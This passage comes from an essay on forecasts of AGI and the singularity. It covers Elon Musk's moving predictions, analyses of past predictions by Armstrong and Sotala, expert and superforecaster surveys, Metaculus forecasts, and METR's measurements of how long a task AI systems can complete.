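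The Davos statement is better evidence of a postponement. There Musk used almost the same words as in 2024 about almost the same event, and the date had moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026 or 2027. He also moved a more ambitious date. In 2024 he expected the total computing power of AI to exceed that of all humans within five years, so by 2029. At Davos, according to PPC Land's *Musk predicts AI will surpass all humanity by 2030 in Davos talk* (2026), he expected AI to be smarter than all of humanity together by 2030 or 2031. (Computing power and intelligence are different things, so this comparison is looser.)

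Between 2022 and 2024 he moved his predicted date for AGI about four years earlier, but since April 2024 he has kept predicting that it is roughly one to two years away.

Critics have offered Musk bets, starting with $500,000 from Wadhwa and Marcus in 2022. Marcus offered $1 million in April 2024, and according to his article *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised this to $10 million. Marcus says that Musk never replied to his offers, but that isn't strong evidence of what Musk believed, since even $10 million means little to him.

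### Do forecasters who profit count?

Marcus suspects that Musk makes these predictions because they raise his companies' share prices. Live Science reports that the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have argued more broadly that the idea of conscious machines is a tactic for selling AI products.

A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it can't show that the claim is false. People can also be optimistic without one. Good, Solomonoff and the young Yudkowsky had no AI company shares to sell, but Good and Yudkowsky still named dates that failed, and Good's was off by more than Musk's has been so far. People who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it, and AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that this selection alone makes experts' dates too early by decades.

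*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that the leaders of AI companies want to promote their work and raise money, and that nobody becomes one without being bullish about AI. But they also see the next generation of systems before anyone else, and they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even if too optimistic. 80,000 Hours expects progress to be slower than they predict, "but maybe only by a few years".

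Executives' statements can also be compared with their own earlier ones. In a September 2026 interview that Marcus quotes at second hand, Altman said that a year before he had not thought the world was on a short-term path to superintelligence, but now thought it might be. Yet in June 2025 he had written in "The Gentle Singularity" that humanity was close to building it. He may mean different things by "close" and "short-term", but readers who took the essay as his forecast have some reason to feel misled.

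### Always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the common joke that AI is always twenty years away against 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Forecasters named dates 15 to 25 years ahead more often than any others. The paper found no support for the folklore that people always predict AI will arrive just before the end of their own lives.

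The most quoted finding of Armstrong and Sotala's paper was that experts' predictions look the same as everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that this finding rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their data had a column for how each forecaster had arrived at the date, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries, but no column for expertise. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry, the same as the number of experts in the paper. The mistake put Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks among both the experts and the non-experts, depending on how they had justified a particular date.

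Armstrong then sorted the same predictions by the forecasters' actual work:

| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found that, among predictions made after 2000, AGI researchers tended to be decades more optimistic than people in other areas of AI, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. AGI researchers may have chosen their field because they were optimistic, so the difference doesn't show that they knew more.

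The predictions also come from a narrow circle. Muehlhauser traced about 70 per cent of 65 collected predictions to three sources: the first AI scientists, a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. Yudkowsky belonged to the second group and co-founded the institute that assembled the collection. The joke is therefore fairly accurate about this circle, but it is weaker evidence of what most AI researchers believed.

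A 1972 survey suggests that many of them were more cautious. Of the 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed, all working in or near the field, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years. Both groups were wrong. The largest group, 42 per cent, correctly expected them to take more than 50 years, which meant after 2022.

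### What surveys ask

In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task. Assuming nothing disrupted science, their combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A later survey by AI Impacts, the project behind both surveys, moved the 50 per cent date forward to 2042.

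This reverses the old pattern. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* found that people who made predictions before 2000 put human-level AI about as many years ahead as people who made them afterwards. If the surveyed researchers had done the same, their predicted date would have moved one year later between 2022 and 2023, but it moved 13 years earlier.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports later dates. Its panel of experts gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If it does, their median date is 2050, and the median date of its superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, is 2047. The experts' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), and an even chance only some years later. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding,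 since the system has to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expected AGI much sooner. In July 2026, their median forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI, which must pass a set of tests, and October 2032 for a fuller version that must also direct a robot to assemble a model car. Vinge's window ends in 2030, between these two dates.

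None of these questions is about Vinge's event, in which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive progress. An AI could do this while still being worse than people at plumbing, so the singularity could arrive before the event in the 2023 survey. It could also arrive later than AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, because a system could be better than 90 per cent of lawyers, chemists and engineers and still not match the best of them. The survey medians are therefore not dates for the singularity, but they are rough evidence of how quickly experts expect AI to improve.

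### Too fast and too slow

In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panels to predict the longest task that an AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The record then was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, at 3.1 hours.

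The experts' forecast implies one doubling about every seven months. That was METR's original estimate, but its January update had already shown much faster growth, so the experts seem to have extended an outdated trend. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, warned about something similar in 1963. He wrote that people tend to extend the past in a straight line although technology grows exponentially, so their prophecies are often "far too conservative".

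The recent experts expected AI to take longer than it did to reach a particular score. The long record of dates that came too early concerns general intelligence, which early researchers expected too soon, in some cases because they misjudged what a score would mean. In the 1950s and 1960s, many believed that a program able to play great chess would capture the essence of human thinking. In 1957 Herbert Simon, another founder of AI research, expected a computer to be world champion within ten years. It took forty, and Deep Blue, the computer that won, could only play chess.

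Simon's chess prediction was too early, but the belief that mastering chess would bring general intelligence was a more serious mistake. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticized the field in 1965, became known for attacking that kind of optimism. Muehlhauser had expected to find Dreyfus's arguments poor but judged them largely correct.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that experts are generally overconfident, that models do better than expert intuition, and that every kind of prediction needs a wider range. The events of 2026 support widening the range in both directions. Forecasters could still expect AI to pass the next test later than it will, and be too quick to assume that a machine that passes can take over from people. In a forecast of the singularity, these two errors would partly cancel out.
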